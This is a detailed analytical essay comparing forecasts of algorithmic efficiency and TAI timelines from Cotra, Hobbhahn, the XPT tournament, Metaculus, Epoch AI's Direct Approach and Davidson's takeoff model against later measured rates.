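A reader of Cotra's 2022 update asked whether she still believed in a 2.5-year halving time. The reader had heard from people including Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI that more recent data pointed to about one year. The table compares these figures with two central measurements and shows each of Hobbhahn's versions as a range from his slower value to his faster one.

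| Estimate | Halving time | Yearly factor | OOM a year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020, weighted average | about 32 months | 1.3x | 0.11 | 14x |
| Hobbhahn, best guess | 19 to 16 months | 1.5x to 1.7x | 0.19 to 0.23 | 76x to 210x |
| Hobbhahn, aggressive version | 16 to 12 months | 1.7x to 2x | 0.23 to 0.30 | 210x to 1,000x |
| Figure attributed to Sevilla and others | 12 months | 2x | 0.30 | 1,000x |
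| Erdil and Besiroglu, image classifiers | 9 months | 2.5x | 0.40 | about 10,000x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, language models | 8.4 months | 2.7x | 0.43 | about 20,000x |

On a logarithmic scale, Hobbhahn's best guess was 23% to 37% of the way from Cotra's rate to the 2.7x a year later measured for language models. The fastest value in his aggressive version was 59% of the way. The 95% interval for the measured rate starts at 1.8x a year. His best guess is below that interval, but his fastest aggressive value is just inside it, as is the one-year figure attributed to Sevilla.

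Hobbhahn's best guess is also close to the 16-month halving time that Cotra started from. In effect, he kept that slow figure and mostly removed her downward adjustment. Erdil and Besiroglu, who both gave him feedback, published their nine-month estimate for image classifiers in the same year. Even his aggressive version was slower than that.

He gave three main reasons for a faster rate, and they have held up to different degrees.

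His first reason was that transformers seemed to be improving faster than the vision models Cotra had used as evidence. They were, if 16 months was the right figure for vision. But Erdil and Besiroglu's rate for vision almost matches the later rate for language models, so the difference between the two fields may have mattered little.

Hobbhahn also thought Cotra had left out "software for hardware", his name for specialised AI chips and the software that uses them more efficiently, such as compilers and programming libraries. Most of these improvements let chips perform the same operations faster, so they count as reductions in the price of compute. Adding them to the rate of algorithmic progress risks counting them twice.

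The third reason was that AI would speed up its own development. Hobbhahn's examples included AI that finds faster ways to multiply matrices (the main arithmetic in a neural network) and narrow systems that assist researchers. This was a reasonable forecast about later years, but it cannot explain why efficiency grew faster than Cotra thought in the decade before 2022.

He was therefore right that the rate was too low, but only partly for the reasons he gave. He had an advantage over Cotra because he could draw on two more years of AI results and on advice from people who were measuring algorithmic progress.

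Hobbhahn argued that someone should replace Cotra's fixed values with probability distributions, but he kept single values for each anchor in his own model. He widened his personal forecast by hand to allow for the missing uncertainty.

With Hobbhahn's best-guess inputs, the median year in which a developer could afford to train TAI moved from about 2052 to about 2036. The aggressive version gave 2032. Algorithmic progress explained only part of the change. By 2036, training at his faster rate of progress would take roughly 15 to 75 times less compute than at Cotra's rate, ignoring her limits on total gains. He also assumed that TAI would need about 32 times less compute to run than Cotra did. In her model, a smaller network also needs less training data, so this would cut training compute by a factor of about 500. A third version, which Hobbhahn called his independent impression, used the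 same algorithmic rates as his best guess but different values for other inputs, and gave a median of 2041.

In December 2023 he wrote that even his aggressive version now seemed too conservative and that his median was 2030 or earlier. He added that Kokotajlo had shown consistently better intuitions about timelines than he had.

### Cotra's own revision

By August 2022, Cotra had moved her median for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She did not publish new halving times for algorithmic progress.

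Her view of how to forecast it did change. Her 2020 report had extended past trends in algorithms, hardware and spending, and she now said she had put little thought into how she did so. She wrote that a better model would make progress depend on investment in research. If AI products became profitable, companies would spend more on improving hardware and software, and progress would exceed the historical trend. AI systems might also automate some of the research. She expected this to raise the rates but did not estimate by how much.

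This was one of seven reasons she gave for shorter timelines, listed roughly in order of importance:

1. A system that automated most AI research would be enough to transform the world, even if it could not yet do all scientific work.
2. Such a system might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, so training with quick feedback could be enough.
3. Simply enlarging language models to about the size of a brain deserved explicit weight as a possible route to TAI.
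4. Investment and automation could speed up progress in hardware and algorithms.
5. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale.
6. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted.
7. A dollar had bought nearly ten times more computation in 2020 than she had estimated.

Cotra did not divide the ten-year change among these reasons, but their order puts a rough limit on the share due to faster research. It ranks fourth, so if the effects add up, it can account for at most a quarter of the total. If the seven reasons together moved her median by 12 to 15 years before opposing considerations brought the change back to ten, faster research would explain no more than three or four years. That includes its effect on hardware, so algorithms alone would explain less.

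Her first reason also involves faster algorithmic progress, but only after AI can do most AI research. She gave the example of a field that needs ten more years to work out how to build an AI scientist. If AI developers made progress ten times faster, the field would need only one year.

One major algorithmic advance, the Chinchilla correction, even pushed Cotra towards *longer* timelines. Her method first fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain and then calculated how much data it needed. The correction called for more data for a model of the same size, which raised her estimate of the compute needed to train it.

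A reader objected that a better training recipe could not increase the compute needed for AI, because developers could always keep using the old one. Another replied that this depended on what was held fixed. The Chinchilla recipe takes more compute for a model of a given size, but less for a given level of performance. Algorithmic efficiency is measured at a given level of performance, so Cotra's method treated an efficiency gain as a reason to expect AI later.

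The new information she used most directly was about hardware. Her correction to the price of computation multiplied the starting value by about nine but did not change its growth rate. In 2022 this correction was larger than the accumulated error in her algorithmic forecast, which was too low by a factor of about four if the true rate was 2.7x a year. But the algorithmic error would keep compounding, and at the same rates it would reach a factor of about 1,500 by 2030.

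## Forecasting tournaments and public forecasting platforms

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asked forecasters about training efficiency in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Question 48 asked by what factor training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030.

The question specified a task, a baseline and two dates, which most earlier forecasts lacked. It is still hard to score because the public record that forecasters relied on ended in 2019.

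### Who answered question 48

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people who had been accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The other 89 were experts in AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. They discussed the questions in teams, and each team wrote a rationale summarising its arguments. The Institute designed the incentives to reward persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

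Most participants did not answer question 48. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), a post written with the Institute, analysed it alongside questions on computing prices and spending. Each of the three questions had answers from 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts. Only five or six of those experts specialised in AI, too few to analyse separately.

For each date, participants estimated five percentiles of the outcome, from the 5th (a value they thought it had a 5% chance of falling below) to the 95th (a value they thought it had a 5% chance of exceeding). The Institute then took the group's median at each percentile.

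From the superforecasters' central forecasts for 2024 and 2030, Hadshar inferred a halving time of 1.6 years, or about 19 months. Efficiency would then grow 1.5x a year and about 13-fold between the two dates. A companion post, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, gives low and high rates for both groups:

| Group | OOM a year | Yearly factor | Gain from 2024 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
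| Superforecasters | 0.09 to 0.20 | 1.2x to 1.6x | 3.5x to 16x |
| Experts | 0.15 to 0.23 | 1.4x to 1.7x | 8x to 24x |

These ranges are probably narrower than the forecasters' actual uncertainty. Hadshar got each low rate by comparing the group's 5th-percentile values for the two dates, and each high rate by comparing its 95th-percentile values. Suppose a forecaster gives low and high values of 100x and 1,000x for 2024, and 500x and 20,000x for 2030. The low values imply a fivefold gain and the high values a 20-fold gain. Yet the same forecaster might think it quite possible for efficiency to start near 100x and end near 10,000x, a 100-fold gain. This method probably explains why the superforecasters' high rate is barely above their central one, since it compares their high forecast for 2030 with an already high forecast for 2024.

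### Extrapolating from 2019

The obvious starting point for forecasters was *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public leaderboard that OpenAI set up after Hernandez and Brown finished their study of image classifiers. Anyone could submit a more efficient result. At the time of the tournament, the best entry for AlexNet-level accuracy was still EfficientNet, with a 44-fold gain, dated 28 May 2019.

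One team showed its arithmetic:

1. It took the 44-fold gain in seven years as its rate.
2. Four more years at that rate, from 2020 to 2024, would bring a further gain of 44<sup>4/7</sup>, or 8.7x. Ten more years, to 2030, would bring 44<sup>10/7</sup>, or 222x.
3. Multiplying each by the existing 44x gave 382x for 2024 and 9,768x for 2030.

The team used the wrong starting date. The 44-fold gain dates from May 2019, so by the end of 2024 the trend would have run for almost 5.6 years instead of four. At one doubling every 16 months, efficiency would double 4.2 times in those 67 months, an 18-fold gain that brings the total to about 800x. By the end of 2030 the same trend would reach about 18,000x. The team's figures were about half what the trend implied.

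This error would affect a score for 2024 but not the growth rate between 2024 and 2030, because it lowers both forecasts by the same proportion. Another team started from the right date, and most of its members extended the 16-month trend to both years.

According to Hadshar, people who simply extended the trend made forecasts above the median. The typical participant expected the halving time to lengthen from 16 months to about 19, a modest slowdown equivalent to a 17% fall in the logarithmic rate. Researchers later measured faster rates than these forecasts implied, and most of the gap comes from the 16-month starting figure, as it did for Cotra.

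### The arguments in the team rationales

Several teams doubted that anyone would keep working on the problem. One noticed that the leaderboard had received no submissions. Another thought researchers were more interested in very large models than in efficient ones, and saw no clear reason why work on large models would also improve efficiency at AlexNet's level. Users might also care more about accuracy than training efficiency, or image classifiers might soon be good enough that further work on them wasn't worthwhile. These were reasonable points about a ten-year-old target, but they have little bearing on efficiency in the rest of AI, where developers had a strong incentive to get more from each training run.

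A member of one team expected long periods with no improvement because the leaderboard had so few entries. But progress can continue without new entries, so this reasoning made sense only as a prediction about the leaderboard itself, and that prediction was correct.

Another rationale was that "a rate of 44X" is hard to sustain and usually reverts to the mean. But 44x was the total gain over seven years, or 1.7x a year. That yearly rate may also be hard to sustain, but it isn't an obvious outlier that should revert to the mean.

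The best argument for a slowdown was that training a good image classifier must take some minimum amount of computation. The team that raised it gave no number, but the argument can be roughly checked against leaderboard figures. AlexNet took 3.1 teraFLOP/s-days (3.1 days at a trillion operations per second), or about 2.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. EfficientNet took about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, which is 4.7 billion operations for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images over the entire training run. An 18,000-fold gain over AlexNet would reduce that to about 12 million operations per image.

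Much of the earlier saving in compute came from making fewer passes through the training images, and little more could be saved that way. EfficientNet needed only about four passes, compared with AlexNet's 90, so a network that sees every image at least once can cut the number by at most another factor of four. Further gains would have to come from using much less compute per image or from skipping some images altogether. Both are possible, but a forecaster had good reason to think that the past trend would not continue unchanged to 2030 for this target.

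Arguments for faster progress were weaker. One team mentioned quantum computing, but that would mainly change the hardware, and the question was about how much computation a method needs. Others said that the technology was young, or that efficiency would become more valuable as growing models reached the limits of available compute. The argument about compute limits was a good prediction about AI development generally, but it was no particular reason to improve small image classifiers.

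The most specific evidence came from a team that looked at Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results. The team found several newer models with good accuracy that used far fewer operations than EfficientNet, and suggested that large gains might already have happened. However, benchmark tables usually list the operations needed to process one image once, and a model that uses few operations per pass can still need many passes to train. When Hernandez and Brown compared EfficientNet with AlexNet, using fewer operations per pass explained only a factor of two of the 44-fold reduction in training compute.

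### Has the question been resolved?

The first deadline passed at the end of 2024. In June 2025 the most recent AlexNet-level entry on OpenAI's leaderboard was still EfficientNet's 44x. Apparently no one had submitted the calculations required to add a better result.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a review of the tournament's early results, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025. The Institute's summary of the findings, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, says that the 38 include AI benchmarks and "other AI progress indicators". It doesn't list them all or give a result for question 48, so it is unclear whether the Institute scored that question.

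The leaderboard is a poor basis for scoring these forecasts, because its empty submissions page could reflect either a lack of progress or a lack of volunteers. Taken literally, the leaderboard would give 44x for 2024. The forecast of 382x would then be almost nine times too high, and a correct extension of the 16-month trend would be 18 times too high.

The closest evidence is Erdil and Besiroglu's study, which used image classifiers published up to 2022. The table shows projections from the leaderboard's 44x in May 2019 to both deadlines, using that study's halving time and the others.

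| Basis | End of 2024 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, no new entries | 44x | – |
| One team's extrapolation | 382x | 9,768x |
| 16-month halving time, from May 2019 | about 800x | about 18,000x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's central rate, from May 2019 | about 8,000x | about 2 million x |

At the fitted rate, both extrapolations for 2024 were far too low. But Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% interval for the halving time runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, and the slowest rate would give a gain of only about 275x by 2024. Both extrapolations fall within the range this interval implies, so the study does not show that either was clearly wrong.

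The faster rate also cannot continue indefinitely at AlexNet's level of accuracy. A two-million-fold gain would leave about 100,000 operations per training image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard size for these networks, contains about 150,000 numbers, so the network could not perform even one operation per number. Developers could shrink the images or use only some of them, but a gain of this size by 2030 is hard to believe. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated progress across many levels of accuracy, and their result applies less well to an old, easy target the further it is extrapolated.

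The leaderboard's rules also excluded some gains that other measurements include. Entrants could train only on ImageNet, with no other images or captions, though they could use automated changes to the images, such as cropping. Epoch AI attributes most of the recent gains in language models to better data, and these rules would largely exclude improvements of that kind.

The superforecasters' implied rate is easier to assess than their forecast for 2024, although the period it covers is not over. The rate was 0.19 OOM a year, a little less than half of Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate of 0.40. Its halving time of 19 months is still within their interval, so the rate is slow for image classification but not clearly wrong. The tournament did not ask about language models, but the rate would have been too slow for them, since it is outside both intervals that Ho and colleagues reported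 in their 2024 study.

Someone could still settle the question for 2030 by repeating Hernandez and Brown's measurements with recent networks.

### Faster than Cotra, slower than Epoch AI

Hadshar used the tournament's results to replace several inputs in Cotra's model. Algorithmic progress was the only one on which the superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
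|---|---|---|
| Halving time of compute requirements | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> in 2025 | 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> in 2024 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |

The price of compute in the Cotra column is her revised figure from 2022, and the rest are from her original model.

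The forecasts about algorithms differ partly because the tournament question covered only a narrow benchmark. Participants had no reason to lengthen the halving time, as Cotra had, to account for a transformative task.

To test how much this mattered, Hadshar estimated the multiplier Cotra had applied to her figures. Hadshar guessed that the fastest halving time in Cotra's evidence was about 14 months before any adjustment, and Cotra's fastest final value was 24 months, which gives a multiplier of about 1.7. The same multiplier turns the superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years into 2.7 years, with a range of 2.55 to 5.78 years. A halving time of 2.7 years is a gain of 1.3x a year, the rate that later commentators usually attribute to Cotra. On this reading, the superforecasters and Cotra extended nearly the same trend but applied it to different tasks, so they did not really disagree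 about algorithms.

Applying the 1.7 multiplier hardly affected the final result. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave a median date for TAI of about 2090 instead of 2050, and a 20% chance instead of 46% that training would be affordable by 2050. Most of the change came from their forecasts of slower growth in spending and slower falls in compute prices, which outweighed their forecast of somewhat faster algorithmic progress.

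Hadshar made a similar comparison with Epoch AI's Direct Approach model from 2023, which estimates compute requirements from scaling laws. One table in the post gives Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress as 0.21 to 0.65 OOM a year, and another gives it as 0.35 to 0.75. The superforecasters' high rate of 0.20 is below Epoch AI's low rate in both tables. The experts' range, which reaches 0.23, slightly overlaps the range in the first table.

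| Input or result | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median year for TAI in the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Here algorithmic progress mattered more. Growth in spending caused the largest part of the difference in dates, but algorithmic progress was close behind.

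Epoch AI based its range on a better source, an analysis from December 2022, after the tournament had closed on 31 October. The best-known study in the summer of 2022 gave a halving time of 16 months, but by the end of the year forecasters could have found an estimate of about nine. The gap between Epoch AI and the superforecasters is therefore due more to when each group looked at the evidence than to how well each reasoned.

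In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of TAI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Cotra's model with their inputs gave about 35%, and the Direct Approach model gave 53%, so neither result reflects what participants believed about AI overall. Participants may have rejected the models or not connected their separate answers. Either way, a person's forecast of algorithmic progress was a poor guide to their forecast of TAI.

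### Questions on public platforms

Forecasting websites have mostly asked about the results of AI research, such as benchmark scores, and much less about efficiency. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) sorts the questions into four categories: benchmark performance, compute, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators. Algorithmic efficiency has no category of its own. The same questions also ran on Hypermind, another forecasting platform, but Prieto's review leaves out those forecasts.

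Metaculus had a related question on whether "high-impact research" on lowering the sample complexity of language-model pre-training would appear before 2026. Sample complexity is the amount of data a model needs to learn something. In late December 2024, the combined estimate from 31 forecasters was 65%.

Better data efficiency can be a large part of algorithmic efficiency, since a model of the same size that learns as much from half the text needs half the computation. But the question doesn't measure how much less data models would need, because the answer could be "yes" whether a method saved a third or 99%. Forecasters who expected efficiency to grow 1.3x a year and 10x a year could both have answered 65%, so the outcome can't show whose estimate was better.

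The term "high-impact" is also a problem, because whether a paper qualifies may depend on how much attention it attracts. A widely cited academic method might save very little compute at the scale of the largest models. Companies also have good reasons to keep efficiency methods secret, so a major improvement inside a leading laboratory might never be published.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and the public about AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Repeated surveys can show when opinions change, which a single tournament can't. But forecasts of capabilities combine beliefs about algorithms with beliefs about spending and chips, so they are only an indirect test of the beliefs about algorithms.

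Scored forecasts are also scarce outside algorithmic efficiency. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### Benchmark scores as indirect evidence

Because there is little direct evidence, forecasters' errors on related questions are useful. If they underestimated benchmark scores, they may have underestimated algorithmic progress too. But more compute can also raise scores, so the inference depends on whether they predicted compute correctly.

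In the XPT they underestimated both. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group had given to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
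| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants seem to have underestimated progress only in AI, at least among the questions with known outcomes. They expected too much progress in green technology. For 2024, superforecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. They had also expected machines to capture 32 times more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines did.

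The superforecasters underestimated spending on training, so models could have outperformed their expectations even if they had judged algorithmic efficiency correctly. Their median estimate for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI put the 2023 figure, based on GPT-4, at $60 million. They also expected slow growth afterwards, with a doubling time of 8.4 years, which would bring $35 million to only about $300 million by 2050.

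Forecasts of compute prices were also poor. Hadshar found that a dollar already bought more computation in 2023 than the top of the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024. One team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had started from an outdated Wikipedia article, so they predicted future prices higher than those already available.

Developers used the savings from better algorithms to train stronger models, and they increased their budgets as well. In their rationales on spending, some teams had argued that better algorithms would make training cheaper and so hold down the cost of the largest runs. That would be true if developers wanted to keep reproducing the same model. Expecting rapid algorithmic progress could therefore lead a forecaster to underestimate both spending and capabilities.

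The Metaculus tournament seems at first to give clearer evidence. Prieto examined the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023 and found the percentile of each forecast at which the true value fell. If forecasters had no bias, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. A cluster near 100 would mean that forecasters had expected too little progress.

He found no overall bias across the questions, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated compute and the number of research papers. For example, their median forecast for the best ImageNet accuracy in January 2022 was 86.9%. The outcome was 88.3%, at about the 92nd percentile of their forecast distribution. For the largest training run by February 2023, their median forecast was 1.8 times the figure used to resolve the question.

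Better performance than expected from less compute than expected would point towards unexpectedly fast algorithmic progress. That conclusion needs caution, however, because the largest training runs were for language models, not for the systems that set records on ImageNet. OpenAI had also probably trained GPT-4 by February 2023 but had not yet released it, so the largest completed run may have been bigger than the largest publicly known one. In that case, the compute forecast might not have been too high.

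Many of the other compute questions had little to do with training AI. Some were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which, as Prieto notes, run numerical simulations. The worst forecasts were of graphics performance per dollar, which fell when a chip shortage raised prices after the pandemic. Forecasters had expected almost three times more performance per dollar in January 2022 than buyers got. Because the shortage affected hardware prices, this error isn't evidence of how well forecasters predict algorithmic progress.

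Some of the benchmark errors also arose because forecasters tended to predict that a record would stand if several months had passed without a new one. A new paper then beat the record by an amount that fitted the trend of previous years. On a question about object detection, for example, forecasters expected almost no change, but a better result appeared about a month after forecasting closed.

The XPT results suggest that ignoring trends made forecasts less accurate. Neither individual participants nor the group's median forecast beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The rule also did well on questions unrelated to AI, partly because many of the variables changed slowly, so its success does not prove that trends in AI are reliable. It is, however, evidence against the approach of participants on question 48 who forecast slower progress than the 16-month trend without a specific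 reason. Following the trend would still have left them with a halving time of 16 months, while the next major study would soon report nine.

Later benchmark forecasts were more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. They were fairly close on two tests of computer use and programming, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Based on some respondents' explanations, Epoch AI thinks many had not extended the existing trend and had overestimated how reluctant companies would be to publish high scores.

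By then, unlike the 2022 participants, forecasters had several years of rapid improvement to extrapolate from. The later forecasters' success does not show that they estimated algorithmic efficiency better, because benchmark trends also reflect growth in compute.

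## The 2023 takeoff and Direct Approach models

In 2023, Epoch AI and Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy each published a model of when advanced AI would arrive. Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow about 1.3x a year for the rest of the 2020s. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model used a typical rate of about 2x a year. Later central estimates for language models are 2.7x a year or more, so both assumptions were probably too low, Davidson's by much more.

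### From research spending to better algorithms

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) kept Cotra's estimates of how much compute advanced AI would need but modeled algorithmic progress differently. Instead of setting a halving time, as Cotra had, Davidson made progress depend on research spending, using a semi-endogenous growth model, in which each improvement takes more research effort than the last.

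His central assumption about algorithms, which he calls software, is that

*A* is proportional to *R*<sup>1.25</sup>,

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *R* is all the money spent on software research so far. Each doubling of *R* brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so efficiency doubles whenever *R* grows by a factor of 1.74. If a field has spent $10 billion, the next doubling costs $7.4 billion, the one after that $12.9 billion and the third $22.5 billion. On a constant budget, each doubling would therefore take longer than the last. Progress continues at a steady rate only if spending grows exponentially.

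In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates that research spending had recently grown about 20% a year. He expects this to rise to 25% after "wake up", his term for when governments and companies recognise how much money advanced AI could make. These are continuous growth rates. Multiplying them by 1.25 gives efficiency growth of 25% before wake-up and 31% after, or 1.28x and 1.37x a year.

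Astral Codex Ten reported in 2023 that Davidson's model put wake-up at about 2034. The model's rate of algorithmic efficiency gains for the 2020s was therefore 1.28x a year, a halving time of 33 months, which is almost the same as Cotra's average.

The match is expected because Davidson had used Cotra's rate to set the 1.25. He wrote that most measurements showed efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming 2.5 years for the algorithms that would train advanced AI. He then compared that rate with what he called a "shaky" estimate of spending growth to calculate how many times efficiency had doubled for each doubling of spending. With the same spending growth and a one-year efficiency doubling time, he would have found about 3 doublings instead of 1.25.

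Davidson called his assumption conservative and estimated that a faster rate would bring advanced AI forward by two to five years. He used the faster rate himself elsewhere in the same summary, where he argued that AI would go from human level to far beyond it in less than a year, in part because software was "already doubling roughly once per year".

His model produced very fast algorithmic progress only once AI systems were doing much of the research. He ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. Ten years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks, the median doubling time for software was 2.9 years. Two years before, it was 1.2 years, and in the final year it was about ten weeks. He therefore forecast efficiency growth of 2x a year or more, but mostly in the 2040s and as a result of automation. Human researchers produced almost all of the gains measured up to 2023.

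### Three versions of Epoch AI's range

The Direct Approach is named for how it estimates the compute that TAI would need. Epoch AI used the Chinchilla scaling law, rather than a comparison with brains, to estimate how much training a model would need before an expert could no longer tell its scientific papers from human ones. Algorithmic progress then reduces the physical compute needed to reach that point.

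The model has three inputs for algorithms. The first is a baseline rate of efficiency growth, and the second is a multiplier for how well that rate carries over to transformative tasks. The product of the two is the yearly growth rate *r*, in OOM. The third input is a limit *L* on the total gain. If *G* = 10<sup>*r*(*t* − 2022)</sup> is the gain by year *t* with no limit, the gain in the model is

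*L*(1 − e<sup>−*G*/*L*</sup>).

This is almost equal to *G* while *G* is small, and levels off as *G* approaches *L*.

The published comparison with the tournament forecasts gave two ranges for the baseline, 0.21 to 0.65 and 0.35 to 0.75 OOM a year. They come from successive versions of the model, and Epoch AI later replaced both:

| In use | Basis | 80% range, OOM a year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
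| Until 31 July 2023 | Poll of Epoch AI's researchers | 0.35 to 0.75 | 2.2x to 5.6x |
| 31 July to 20 October 2023 | Trend in computer vision | 0.21 to 0.65 | 1.6x to 4.5x |
| From 20 October 2023 | Trend in computer vision, revised | 0.244 to 0.775 | 1.8x to 6.0x |

The start date for the middle range is an inference, because Epoch AI recorded only when it dropped that range. The technical appendix still has the first version's numbers, which may be why both ranges stayed in use.

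None of the three forecasts was based on a measured trend in language models. The later two relied on Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers. Ho and colleagues did not publish their estimate for language models until 2024.

The model's final rate was the baseline times the multiplier, which Epoch AI's researchers also voted on. Most expected progress towards transformative tasks to be slower than progress in vision. According to the appendix, the median multiplier was 0.66, with an 80% range from about 0.36 to 1.24. If Epoch AI kept the multiplier unchanged, the typical rate was 0.37 OOM a year (2.3x) in the first version and 0.27 (1.8x) in the last.

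The limit on gains was much looser than Cotra's, with a median of about 160,000x compared with the 1,000x she allowed for her most heavily weighted anchor. At 2.3x a year, efficiency would take about 14 years to reach the median limit, so the limit would rarely have affected forecasts for the 2020s.

The final version gave a median TAI date of 2029, while the version in the tournament comparison gave 2036. Epoch AI had raised its range for spending growth by more than its range for algorithmic progress in October 2023, so faster spending growth probably explains most of the change. Epoch AI presented these dates as extrapolations of trends, not as its considered view.

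### Crox's check and Alexander's figures

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with trends that Epoch AI had published since 2023. He concluded that effective compute was growing about 12x a year, while Davidson's model had it growing about 2.5x a year. Scott Alexander drew on the same work in a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten but gave the two rates as 10.7x and 3.6x.

| | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
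|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model, from Crox | about 2x | about 1.3x | about 2.5x |
| Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, from Astral Codex Ten | 2.8x | 1.3x | 3.6x |
| Epoch AI's trends, from Crox | 4x to 5x | 3x | about 12x |
| Epoch AI's trends, from Astral Codex Ten | 3.6x | 3.0x | 10.7x |

The first two figures for physical compute are what remains after dividing the total by the algorithmic rate.

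The two totals for actual growth use the same algorithmic rate and differ only in physical compute. Crox noted that Epoch AI's separate trends don't quite match its headline figure for physical compute. Training spending grew 2.6x a year and compute per dollar grew about 35% a year, which together give 3.5x, but the headline figure was 4.6x. Using the separate trends gives a total near 10.7x, while using a rounded headline figure gives 12x or more. The difference hardly matters for judging the forecasts.

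The totals for the forecasts are harder to reconcile. The default settings of Davidson's model reproduce Crox's 2.5x. In those settings, chips' share of the world economy grows 19% a year, the share of chips used for the largest training run grows 55%, and the economy grows 3%. Together these give 1.9x, and slow improvement in chips raises the growth in physical compute to about 2x. Multiplying by 1.28x for algorithms gives 2.5x.

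Alexander's 3.6x would require physical compute to grow faster than those settings allow. He may have meant an average across Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, or included the years after wake-up. It may also be a mistake, since he gives the same figure for the actual growth of physical compute. 2.5x is the safer figure for Davidson's assumptions about the 2020s.

The share of the error attributed to algorithms depends heavily on which pair of figures is used. With Alexander's pair, algorithms account for 77% of the error in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. With Crox's pair, they account for about 54% and underestimated physical compute accounts for the rest, which means Davidson made two errors of similar size.

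Crox also had to decide why algorithms had improved so quickly. He kept Davidson's 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research, which he thought Epoch AI's studies supported, and raised the growth of research effort from about 1.2x to 2.4x a year. Efficiency then grows by 2.4<sup>1.25</sup>, or 3x, a year. He could also have reached 3x by keeping the growth of effort at about 1.2x and assuming about 5.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research.

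The past rate of progress doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but they imply very different futures. If research had become that productive, a large workforce of AI researchers would improve algorithms far faster than in Crox's version, so his choice was the cautious one.

### What the error did to the date

A simple extrapolation shows roughly how much these errors could matter. Davidson's median estimate was that human-level AI would take 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, and the largest training run so far had used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Effective compute therefore had to grow by 11.5 orders of magnitude. The table shows when it would reach that level if it grew at constant rates from 2022, with 4x a year as the corrected rate for physical compute.

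| Rates | Growth in effective compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's rates for the 2020s | 2.5x | 2051 |
| Only algorithms corrected, to 3x | 5.9x | 2037 |
| Only physical compute corrected, to 4x | 5.1x | 2038 |
| Both corrected | 12x | 2033 |

Correcting algorithms alone removes 14 years, and correcting physical compute alone removes 13. Correcting both removes only 18 years, because each correction has less effect once the other is made. Averaging over the two possible orders of correction attributes 53% of the change to algorithms.

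In Davidson's actual model, the same errors had a much smaller effect. Crox took 2040 as the original date at which AI could automate the whole economy and found that using Epoch AI's trends moved it to late 2034, a change of a little over five years rather than 18.

Davidson's model was less sensitive for two reasons. Slow growth did not last, because investment rose after wake-up and AI then began to speed up its own development, which is how the model reached 2040 instead of 2051. Faster growth did not last either, because Davidson limited the largest training run to 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. When training compute grew quickly, it reached that limit sooner and its growth then had to slow.

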